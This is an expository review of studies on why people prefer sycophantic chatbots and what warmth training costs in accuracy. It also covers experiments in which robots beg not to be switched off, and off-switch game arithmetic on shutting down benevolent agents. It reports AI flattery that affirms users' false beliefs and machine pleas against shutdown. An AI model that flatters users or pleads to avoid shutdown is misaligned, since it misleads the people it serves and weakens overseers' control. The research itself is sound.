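People were randomly assigned to the four agents, so differences in how often they kept each one must come from how the agents played. The result for warmth is less certain because enjoying the game might have led people both to rate an agent as warm and to keep it. Rating the agent's warmth just before the decision may also have brought warmth to mind.

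In two earlier experiments, with 101 and 99 people, participants played with all four agents and said they liked the considerate ones best. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, and in general, among agents that seemed equally warm, they favoured the less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and leave the explanation to later research. It may be because a skilful selfish player takes more of your coins. Marta might likewise prefer the less competent of two assistants if she thought both were working for her insurer.

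Some participants had strong feelings about these small coloured squares. One wrote of wanting to delete a selfish agent from the game, and others felt guilty about taking coins from a considerate one. But the agents had no opinions and never spoke, so their warmth depended on whose interests they served, as in the token game the same researchers used later. The experiment shows that people tend to keep an agent that seems to be on their side, but not whether they would still keep it if it told them they were wrong.

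### Choosing among three advisers

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested reactions to disagreement more directly. They asked 500 US adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Participants then had a three-turn conversation with each of three AIs. The sycophantic AI supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and made counterarguments. All three used the same language model and had the same instructions on tone. Participants saw them only as Models A, B and C, in random order, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

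Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. If they had picked at random, each of the three AIs would have received about 167 votes. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

The reported chi-square statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even split, also reveals how the other 227 people divided. Only one split produces the published value of 103.35:

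(273 − 166.7)² / 166.7 + (125 − 166.7)² / 166.7 + (102 − 166.7)² / 166.7 ≈ 103.35

The sycophantic AI got 273 of the 500 votes, so it would have won even if everyone else had voted for the same rival. The other two AIs got 125 and 102 votes, though the statistic doesn't identify which got which. The sycophantic AI's majority is narrow, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 59%, so close to half of users might prefer a different AI.

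People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than people who chose the challenging AI to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. Ibrahim and colleagues report no distinctive reason for choosing the neutral AI.

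These reasons don't match what people say they want from an AI. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted understanding and validation much more from people than from an AI, and practical advice about equally from both. A designer who relied on these answers would concentrate on advice and might lose users to a product that made them feel understood.

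The neutral AI was also less affirming than most chatbots. Language models tend to affirm users without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral AI's replies. Participants therefore chose between one AI that affirmed them and two that gave them little or no affirmation. Their choice also had no practical consequences, unlike the one in Coins, where people had to play the next round as they had decided.

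Even a consequential choice of this kind would not show that people had abandoned the other two AIs. Participants had to name one favourite and could not answer "all of them" or "none". Marta might pick the sycophantic AI to talk to after a bad day and still want the challenging one to check her plan to remortgage the house. To measure abandonment, a researcher could take away each participant's favourite and offer the remaining AIs one at a time, with the option of using neither. If most people accepted the challenging AI, its low share of first choices would suggest that they liked another AI more, not that they rejected the challenging one.

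Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence that people will keep using an AI they might not have chosen. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, they assigned each participant to one of the three AIs or to a group without an AI. They asked those with an AI to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions, and 84.3% completed all 12. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three AIs. However, participants were paid and got a $10 bonus for finishing, a reason to return that ordinary users lack.

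Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI came closer to treating it as an alternative to friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. People choosing between three AIs after a few minutes could not have taken these effects into account.

### Political opinions and accusations of bias

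Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the same preference in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes the procedure for gun control. Participants first said how far they supported it and how certain they were. They then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot that had no special instructions, was told to validate their beliefs, or was meant to challenge them. The research covered four political topics and four language models. People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the challenging ones and chose to interact with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* notes that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed.

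Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This is another reason to doubt Hall's survey, since some of his raters may have judged answers unslanted because they agreed with them.

People can recognize sycophancy when a researcher asks about it directly, although Rathje and colleagues interpret their results as blindness to it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots sycophancy scores 2.32 standard deviations higher than those of less sycophantic ones. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen highly sycophantic chatbot will score higher than a randomly chosen less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. The scores differed most for uncritical agreement and least for excitement.

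Both results can be true, because agreeing with someone is not the same as being biased. Marta could notice that an assistant always takes her side on hunting and conclude that it has looked at the evidence. A study would have to ask about both agreement and bias to capture what she noticed and how she interpreted it.

Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but that people enjoyed them because of the validation. A chatbot that treats the user's concerns as reasonable and then gives the evidence on both sides might therefore keep most of the enjoyment and avoid most of the harm.

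### How much agreement people want

How much people like a more agreeable agent depends on how much agreement they are used to, so these choices don't show that more agreement always makes an agent more likable. Ordinary chatbots are already quite sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

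Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems do, and half talked to a model that endorsed them less often. On 7-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 1 point more convinced than the others that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

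Participants also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher, or about 9%, according to a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Willingness to return is a weaker measure than a choice between models, since participants had used only one and gave up nothing by saying they would return. But each had discussed a dispute that mattered to them, so the result is more convincing than a rating of a stranger's conversation.

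The sycophantic model in this experiment was roughly a normal chatbot, so the model people valued less was one that affirmed them less than normal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested a chatbot that affirms people more than normal. They gave one language model four sets of instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, an ordinary version had no added instructions about its style, and two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The table shows how three of these versions did on standard tests without human participants. In the second test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer.

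| Version | Agreed with views the user had stated | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used one version to get feedback on emails they had written, including a complaint about noisy neighbours. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

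Users may therefore penalise an agent that affirms them less than they expect without rewarding one that affirms them more. If that is right, a developer would gain little by making a chatbot more sycophantic, but could lose users by making it less so. However, users only rated the agents, and letting them choose between the ordinary version and a more sycophantic one would be a better test.

The low rating for respect is odd, because the objective version had instructions to remain respectful and not be harsh. Participants seem to have taken disagreement as rudeness. If so, it would be hard for a developer to fix the problem just by making the agent more polite.

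The tasks also gave users little chance to see the value of the objective version. The policy questions had no right answers, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback. People might rate such an agent more highly if its disagreement saved them from a mistake. Marta, for example, would probably forgive some bluntness from an assistant that correctly disputed her arithmetic.

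### Compliments and changes of mind

In ordinary conversation, an agent that agrees with users often also praises them. Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and praise separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that presented both sides and then asked for their opinion. Some chatbots then moved to the user's side, while others stayed balanced. Half of each kind praised the user, and half had a neutral, professional manner.

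Participants rated how sincere and genuine the chatbot seemed, which Sun and Wang call perceived authenticity, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Stayed balanced | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary manner | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Switching to the user's position made the complimentary chatbot seem 0.48 points less authentic and the neutral one 0.38 points more authentic. Users who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more and to intend to keep using it. The two chatbots probably differed because users see praise combined with agreement as an attempt to please, but see agreement without flattery as a considered opinion. If Marta's assistant praised her views on hunting and said it shared all of them, she might suspect its motives. She would have less reason to doubt a plain statement in favour of hunting, even if the assistant had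 just adopted that opinion to suit her.

Agreement and compliments also had separate effects. Chatbots that moved to the user's side provoked less irritation and resistance, whether or not they were complimentary. Complimentary chatbots gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there, which was associated with more trust. Compliments can therefore raise trust through this sense of presence, but can also lower it when combined with agreement.

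The pattern in the table needs replication. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. None of the chatbots opposed the user. The balanced ones gave both sides, so the experiment can't show how compliments affect trust in an agent that disagrees with the user.

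### Liking an agent and doing what it says

An agent that people enjoy may have less influence on them. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. The second used moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People again liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. In a game in which each side could cooperate or not, people with a humanlike partner cooperated less over time, while those with a robotic partner kept cooperating at a steady rate.

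Scott-Sharoni attributes the result to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. An agent that sounds human may lose that advantage. The result was weaker in the most realistic experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, where people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Georgia Tech gives no effect sizes, and sounding human is only one part of a friendly manner, so making an assistant colder on this evidence alone would be rash.

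A study of charity donations found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots that asked them to give to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and found it less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to donate more. Genç and colleagues had predicted that the optimistic chatbots would raise more. They suggest that pessimistic language may increase donations by putting people in a bad mood, and warn that designers could use it to manipulate people.

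Across participants, however, those who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to donate. Trust and compliance can be positively correlated across people even when a change to the agent lowers trust and raises compliance. A researcher who saw only the correlation might advise a charity to make its chatbot more cheerful, which might reduce donations.

Marta may choose one assistant but be more likely to follow the advice of another. She might keep the chatty version and ignore its reminders about the tax deadline, even though she would have acted on the same reminder from a version with an impersonal tone. A company that counts only subscriptions would consider the chatty version a success.

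### What a warmer manner costs in accuracy

Developers can give users the manner they like by training a model to be warm, but the training may change more than the model's manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that it also makes models more sycophantic. The version later published in *Nature* has a more cautious title, with the wording "can reduce accuracy".

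Models that learned to be warm became less reliable, which is surprising because the instructions for making a response warmer required every factual detail to stay the same. The instructions also called for empathy, caring language, reassurance and an informal style, as if the writer were speaking to a trusted friend, none of which requires a false statement.

One explanation is that a model learns from people's writing that warmth and agreement go together. Friends who comfort each other often leave mistakes uncorrected, and a model trained to sound like a friend might pick up that habit along with the tone. The instructions also called for acknowledging and validating the user's feelings, and a model that validates a feeling may easily go on to validate the belief behind it.

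In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues separately varied whether a response took the user's side and whether its style was warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like. Taking the user's side affected whether people thought they were in the right and wanted to make amends, but the style made no detectable difference to either. A friendly tone may therefore be fairly harmless if the content stays the same, but become a problem when training for that tone also changes the content.

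Users choosing between agents would find it hard to tell that a warmer one may correct them less. Suppose Marta tries the standard and warm versions of an assistant for an evening each. Both answer her questions correctly, and she picks the warm one because it is nicer. In March, during a terrible week, she tells it she is sure she has paid the property tax, but she hasn't. The standard version would have checked and corrected her. The warm one says that she has enough to worry about and that it is glad the tax is done.

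She would learn what her choice had cost only when the fine arrived, and even then she might blame herself. A company that looked at her choice would conclude that customers want the warm version. A fairer experiment would have people use each version long enough to be affected by its mistakes, show them which version made which mistakes, and only then ask them to choose.

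## Studying the decision to switch an agent off

Shutting an agent down, unlike leaving it, stops it for everyone who uses it. Researchers have mostly studied this decision with robots. They measure reluctance by counting refusals, timing hesitation, or asking people to rate how acceptable a shutdown is.

These measures can give conflicting results. If Marta hesitates for a minute and then presses the button, a count of refusals will show no reluctance. She might also say in a survey that shutting down an AI is acceptable, then find that she can't do it when the assistant asks her not to. Hesitation is the hardest of the three to interpret, since people may pause out of sympathy or curiosity, or because they aren't sure which button to press.

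### A cat-shaped robot and a dial

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play Mastermind with a cat-shaped robot called iCat. Each person and the robot worked as a team for eight minutes to find hidden combinations of colours. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and its manner was either agreeable or not. The agreeable version asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion, while the other insisted that it was its turn. "Agreeable" therefore meant pleasant. The robot expressed no opinions that players could share or reject, and both versions were on the player's side in the game.

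Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, every version of the robot begged to stay on. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. They could turn the dial back or leave the robot on, and the experimenter did not press them.

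All 38 people in the analysis switched the agent off. The table shows the average number of seconds between the order and the moment the dial reached "off".

| | Agreeable manner | Less agreeable manner |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 (8 people) | 15.3 (8 people) |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 (11 people) | 11.8 (11 people) |

Manner and intelligence both had statistically significant effects. With the two rows combined, people hesitated for 24.8 seconds with the agreeable robot and 13.3 seconds with the other. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of this time passed before people began to turn it.

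The groups were very small, and Bartneck and colleagues urge "great care" with the results. They found that people hesitated almost three times as long with the clever, agreeable robot as with its opposite, but this estimate is imprecise because the average of 34.5 seconds has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 54 seconds.

Bartneck and colleagues interpret hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive, because switching it off wouldn't matter otherwise. But they don't report asking participants whether it seemed alive. The measured time also included the robot's begging, and some people may have waited for it to finish out of politeness. Enjoyment alone doesn't explain the hesitation, since participants said they liked playing more with the robot that gave poor suggestions but took longer to switch off the one that gave good ones.

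Nobody in the experiment refused to switch the robot off, so IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* overstated the result when it said that humans have trouble killing robots and that most of us find it very difficult to flip the switch.

### What happens when a robot begs

Because iCat begged everyone, the experiment can't show whether begging makes a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested this with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with the others it kept to the task. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.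 The robot begged 43 randomly chosen participants not to, and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

Of these 43 people, 13 left it on, a share of

13 / 43 ≈ 30%

In the comparison group, where the robot said nothing, 1 of 42 people (about 2%) left it on. The difference between the groups is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 42. This is good evidence that the plea itself changed people's decisions. However, the 13 people who left the robot on after its plea were turning down an offer, which is easier than refusing an order.

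All 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid.
- Six did not want to act against its will.
- Three said they had a free choice.
- Two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
- One said the robot's objection was a surprise.

Making the robot more sociable had no detectable effect on whether people switched it off. People liked the sociable version better, and those who liked the robot more felt more anxious afterwards. A friendly manner may therefore make switching a robot off more unpleasant without making people less likely to do it.

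People who switched the robot off hesitated longest when it had kept strictly to the task and then begged, taking 14.4 seconds on average. The average was 6.2 seconds when the sociable robot begged, and roughly 4 to 5 seconds when either version did not beg. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after the plea ended, so the extra time was not spent listening to it.

These averages can be misleading because they exclude everyone who left the robot on. Suppose five people would hesitate for 2, 4, 6, 20 and 30 seconds before switching a robot off, an average of 12.4 seconds. If a more moving plea persuades the two slowest to leave it on, the average for the other three is 4 seconds, and the plea would seem to have made people less reluctant. Researchers can avoid this by reporting refusals alongside the times, or by using a statistical method that treats a refusal as a delay that had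 not ended when the experiment did.

### Disobeying an order

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, put people under more pressure. They told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The experimenter was in the room, behind a partition.

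Őrsi and colleagues report that 35 students, or 33%, did not switch the robot off. But this count includes students who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter reassured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, and the description of the procedure implies that they then switched it off. So 33% is probably an overestimate of how many would have defied the order. The study also had no group in which the robot kept quiet, so we can't tell how many students would have hesitated anyway.

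Some students had worked with the robot as equals, some had supervised it, and some had only talked to it. The shares who left it on were 34%, 29% and 36% respectively, too close together to show any effect. Power over the robot did seem to affect timing, as supervisors who switched it off did so faster than other students, while those who left it on took longer to decide. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024), a thesis based on the same experiment, reports average hesitation of 8.8 to 45.2 seconds, depending on the group.

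Students who left the robot on generally took longer to decide than those who switched it off. A long pause can therefore mean that someone is reluctant to switch off a robot or to disobey a person.

The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, positive attitudes towards robots made people more likely to leave the robot on, but the result comes from a scale of negative attitudes. In a direct comparison, students who switched the robot off did not differ significantly in negative attitudes from those who didn't (p = 0.39). Őrsi and colleagues then tried several statistical models. In the one they chose, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67, which would raise a 67% chance to about 77%. Trying several models makes a chance finding more likely, so this result needs replication. It does fit Horstmann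 and colleagues' finding that the plea delayed people with less negative attitudes but had no detectable effect on those with very negative ones.

Students who felt more tension about the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. But they rated their tension after deciding, so some of it may have come from ignoring an instruction.

### A robot arm that collapses or folds

A shutdown can upset people even if the robot doesn't object. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work with interest. A researcher then asked each student to press the power switch to stop the arm from overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, it slowly folded in on itself before the power went off.

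Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the movement in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of the 20 who saw it fold described it negatively, and most of the rest said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. Students also rated the folding arm as more intelligent and more lifelike.

The last result complicates Bartneck and colleagues' account that people find a shutdown troubling because the robot seems alive, since the more lifelike arm caused less distress. Whether people picture the shutdown as death or as sleep may matter as much as whether the robot seems alive. But Oberlender and Erel report no refusals, so their experiment can't show whether a gentler ending makes people more willing to press the switch. They also caution that students may have told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear.

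### Asking whether a shutdown is acceptable

People seem much less troubled when they judge a shutdown from a description. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 US adults, representative by sex, age and political affiliation. Participants rated actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral.

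| Action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| A workplace treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard at will | 3.65 |
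| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 |

People found it more acceptable to delete an AI companion that begs for its life than to insult Siri. Eriksson and colleagues call this a paradox, and suggest that people extend good manners to AI while regarding it as a tool that humans control. Wording also made a large difference to the ratings. People rated treating an AI as property to be discarded "at will" below neutral, but rated shutting down one that claims to be conscious well above neutral.

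Each participant rated only 12 of the 100 actions, so each action received about 70 ratings. The averages also don't show how many people objected. If 70% of people gave the organisation's shutdown a 6, 15% gave it a 4 and 15% gave it a 3, the average would be 5.25, almost exactly what the survey found.

### Why the laboratory and the survey might differ

Part of the gap may not be real. Most people in the laboratory did switch the robot off, including 70% of those in Horstmann and colleagues' study whose robot begged them not to. Participants in that study rated their scruples about switching it off at an average of only 39 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 101 (very big ones), though answers varied widely. The survey also measured what people consider permissible, which is different from what they would choose to do. Marta may think it acceptable to sell her late father's rifle but choose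 to keep it.

Physical presence could explain some of what remains, since a robot in the room is harder to ignore than one described in writing. But presence alone does little, because 41 of the 42 people whose robot kept quiet switched it off. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* provides indirect evidence from a different kind of request. Participants did a tedious visual search task, and when they asked to stop, a robot or human coach urged them to keep practising. Some had the coach in the room and others saw it on live video. People obeyed robots for up to 11 minutes, but the coach's physical presence made little difference. A robot's plea to stay on might therefore work nearly as well over video as in person, though nobody in that study had to switch anything off.

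It may also be harder to press a switch yourself than to approve of someone else doing it. The survey ratings fit this idea: the organisation's shutdown scored half a point higher than deleting one's own companion. But the description of deleting a companion also mentions feelings and the word "killed", and with so few ratings per action the difference could be chance. In the laboratory experiments, anyone who used the switch pressed it themselves, so the results can't isolate the effect of doing it personally. A researcher could test this by having participants hear the same plea and then either press the switch or tell an assistant to press it.

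Surprise explains why people hesitated to switch a robot off better than it explains why some refused. Horstmann and colleagues think people paused longest when the task-focused robot begged because the plea clashed with their impression of it. Yet people were not significantly more likely to leave that robot on, and only one of the 14 who left a robot on mentioned surprise. In Őrsi and colleagues' interviews, about half the students said they had been surprised. Survey participants read about the plea and the shutdown in the same sentence and had time to consider both. Researchers could test the effect of surprise by warning half the participants that the robot will beg.

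The experimenter's wishes could make people more or less likely to switch a robot off. An explicit order may make them switch off a robot they would rather leave on. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the corresponding experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, where the apparent victim was a person, 40% went that far. But participants may also guess that a robot begs to stay on because the researchers hope to see compassion, and leave it on to please them.

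Horstmann and colleagues carefully worded the shutdown as an offer, but their participants rated the announcement 2.92 on average on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), so many may still have thought the experimenter wanted the robot off. Orders alone don't seem to decide the outcome, though. A third of Őrsi and colleagues' students held back despite a direct instruction, while none of Bartneck and colleagues' participants did. Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. For example, Bartneck and colleagues repeated the order at the moment of shutdown, and their robot protested without saying it was afraid.

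Shutdown experiments have isolated only one of these influences, the plea, by random assignment. The plea can't explain the gap by itself, because the survey descriptions also included pleas. Hearing a plea rather than reading about one may make the difference. To test this, a researcher could present the same plea as a written description, in a live text chat or through a robot, ask all participants whether a shutdown would be acceptable, and then give them the switch.

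### From robots to software agents

The robot experiments show that a few words from a machine can change what people do, even after only ten minutes with it. A chatbot can produce the same words, so developers should not assume that users will always switch one off when they ought to. But the 30% figure doesn't apply to chatbots, which have no face and no body that can collapse. A typed plea may move people less than a spoken one, though it could move them more if they have confided in the agent for a year.

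Switching an agent off can also mean different things. Horstmann and colleagues' participants had no reason to think that switching Nao off would destroy it, while Bartneck and colleagues told theirs that switching iCat off would erase its personality forever. Closing a chat window ends a conversation but leaves the agent running, and deleting an account may remove one user's history while the model keeps serving everyone else. Often only the company can shut the model down, so users can only react to its decision. A study of software should tell participants exactly what will stop, whether anyone can restore it and who else will lose it.

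Laboratory participants also lost nothing by switching the robot off, since they weren't going to use it again. If Marta switched her assistant off, she would have to handle her bills herself. If she kept it running after it begged her not to shut it down, she might feel sorry for it or might just dread the paperwork. Offering her an equally good replacement, already set up, would help to show which.

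None of these experiments varied whether the robot shared people's opinions, so they offer no direct evidence about whether people would shut down a helpful agent that disagrees with them. Researchers could test this by giving households a polite, competent assistant for a month, with half getting a version that opposes something they value. At the end, each household could keep the assistant or shut it down, and in half the homes in each group it would ask not to be shut down. This would show whether disagreement makes a shutdown more likely and whether a plea still works when people dislike the agent's views.

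Such a study would also avoid having an experimenter in the next room, and the software could record the time between opening the shutdown menu and confirming the choice. Marta might take forty seconds because she felt guilty or because she was checking that she had saved her tax records. The log would look the same in both cases, so the researchers would still have to ask her why she waited.

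## Judging whether it makes sense to shut down a benevolent agent

Someone who shuts down a well-meaning agent may be acting on prejudice or on a sensible reading of the evidence. To learn how people make this decision, researchers would need to vary the agent's benevolence separately from how well its values match the participants', then let participants shut it down. No published experiment appears to have done this, so anyone judging whether shutting down a benevolent agent makes sense has to rely on argument and indirect evidence. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) recorded how much 24 students said they trusted an agent and whether they agreed with its recommendations, but neither measure is a decision to shut it down. *When a feature becomes a bug* asked 519 people how willing they would be to deactivate a robot, and those who were more willing expected to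 feel less discomfort.

### Inferring benevolence

Marta can see her assistant's actions but not its goals. A well-meaning assistant would pay her bills on time, and so would one that was building her trust in order to misuse it later.

Users therefore go by other signs. In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), users of a birdwatching app believed it was benevolent because they thought well of the birdwatching community, which includes the app's developers. Two of them wanted the app to use their data, while another found voice assistants creepy because they might be monitoring people. A good reputation is reasonable evidence about the developers rather than the app itself. If Marta's hunting association had only put its name on another company's assistant, she would be trusting people who didn't develop it.

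Some other signs are weaker. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) found that people who see an assistant as more like a person also tend to credit it with more benevolence, even after allowing for how intelligent it seems (standardised coefficient 0.335). People whom Myers and Everett led to expect a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and style separately, sycophantic responses raised moral trust by 0.59 points.

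Users may also misjudge an agent because of luck. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes two equally able students who get identical advice from the same AI but receive different grades. The difference in grades isn't evidence about the AI, but the paper predicts that such outcomes will bias people's beliefs about an agent's benevolence. Marta might start to doubt her assistant's intentions after a bad month for her investments.

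### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta is 90% sure her assistant is benevolent. Keeping it is worth +10 to her if she is right and −40 if it is harmful, and switching it off is worth 0. The expected value of keeping it is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5

so she should keep it. Then it recommends the anti-hunting charities. She thinks a benevolent assistant would disagree with her like this 20% of the time and a harmful one 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is benevolent:

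(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

The expected value of keeping it is now

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5

and switching it off is reasonable. The assistant is still three times as likely to be benevolent as harmful. If many users in Marta's position switched theirs off, three quarters of the agents they lost would be good ones, and each user would still have made a sensible decision on the evidence available.

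The answer depends heavily on the stakes and on how sure Marta was at the start. With these stakes, she should keep the assistant as long as she is more than 80% sure it is benevolent. If she had started out 95% sure, the same disagreement would have left her about 86% sure, and keeping it would still be worth about +3. A long record of good service can give her that extra confidence, but only if a harmful assistant would have been less likely to produce the same record.

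The difference between 20% and 60% matters even more. If benevolent and harmful assistants would disagree with Marta equally often, the disagreement isn't evidence of either. She should remain 90% sure, keeping the assistant is still worth +5, and shutting it down is a mistake. Disagreements about party politics may well be like this, because well-meaning people support every major party, and a developer who wanted to cheat customers would have no obvious reason to prefer one party's opinions.

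Disagreement could be reassuring. A manipulative agent has reason to agree with users, since they trust it more when it does. If a harmful assistant would contradict Marta 10% of the time and a benevolent one 20%, a disagreement should raise her confidence that the assistant is benevolent from 90% to about 95%. But advice that sends her money to someone connected with the developer is much more likely from a harmful assistant. So Marta should ask who gains from the recommendation before she considers whether it agrees with her.

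She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the assistant objects to hunting on Monday and again on Tuesday, she learns almost nothing new from the second objection. But an unrelated disagreement that was just as suspicious would lower her confidence from 75% to 50%.

A value mismatch can also make an assistant less useful without making it more likely to be harmful. Marta may now ignore its advice on donations, which might reduce the benefit of a good assistant from 10 to 9. If she is still 90% sure the assistant is good, keeping it is worth 0.9 × 9 − 4 = +4.1. The benefit would have to fall below about 4.4 before she should switch it off for this reason alone.

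### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to work out what an off switch is worth when people may misuse it. In its model, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise *U* but is uncertain what *U* is.

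They prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting. The human allows good actions and stops bad ones, so her choice adds information the robot lacks. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains

Δ = min(P(U > 0) × average benefit when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average harm when U < 0)

With Marta's starting figures, the two terms are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.1 × 40 = 4, so a faultless switch adds 4. She would get 9 on average instead of 5, because she would keep every good assistant and stop every harmful one.

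People do make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If Marta wrongly stops a good assistant in a share *e* of cases and fails to stop a harmful one in a share *m*, the switch gives her

9 × (1 − e) − 4 × m

If she always stops harmful assistants, *m* is 0 and the switch does more good than harm as long as she wrongly stops fewer than about 44% (4/9) of good ones. If she misses half of the harmful ones, that limit falls to about 22%. The table applies the formula to several cases. The 40% in the last row is also invented.

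| What Marta does | Good assistants stopped | Harmful assistants stopped | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no switch | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Uses the switch faultlessly | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |
| Switches off any assistant that disagrees, when harmful ones disagree more often | 20% | 60% | 5.6 |
| Switches off any assistant that disagrees, when both kinds disagree equally often | 40% | 40% | 3.0 |

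Disagreement is a poor guide to whether an assistant should be switched off, even when it carries some information. Switching off every assistant that disagrees is worth only 0.6 more than having no switch, because Marta loses a fifth of the good assistants and keeps two fifths of the harmful ones. When disagreement carries no information, she would be better off without a switch.

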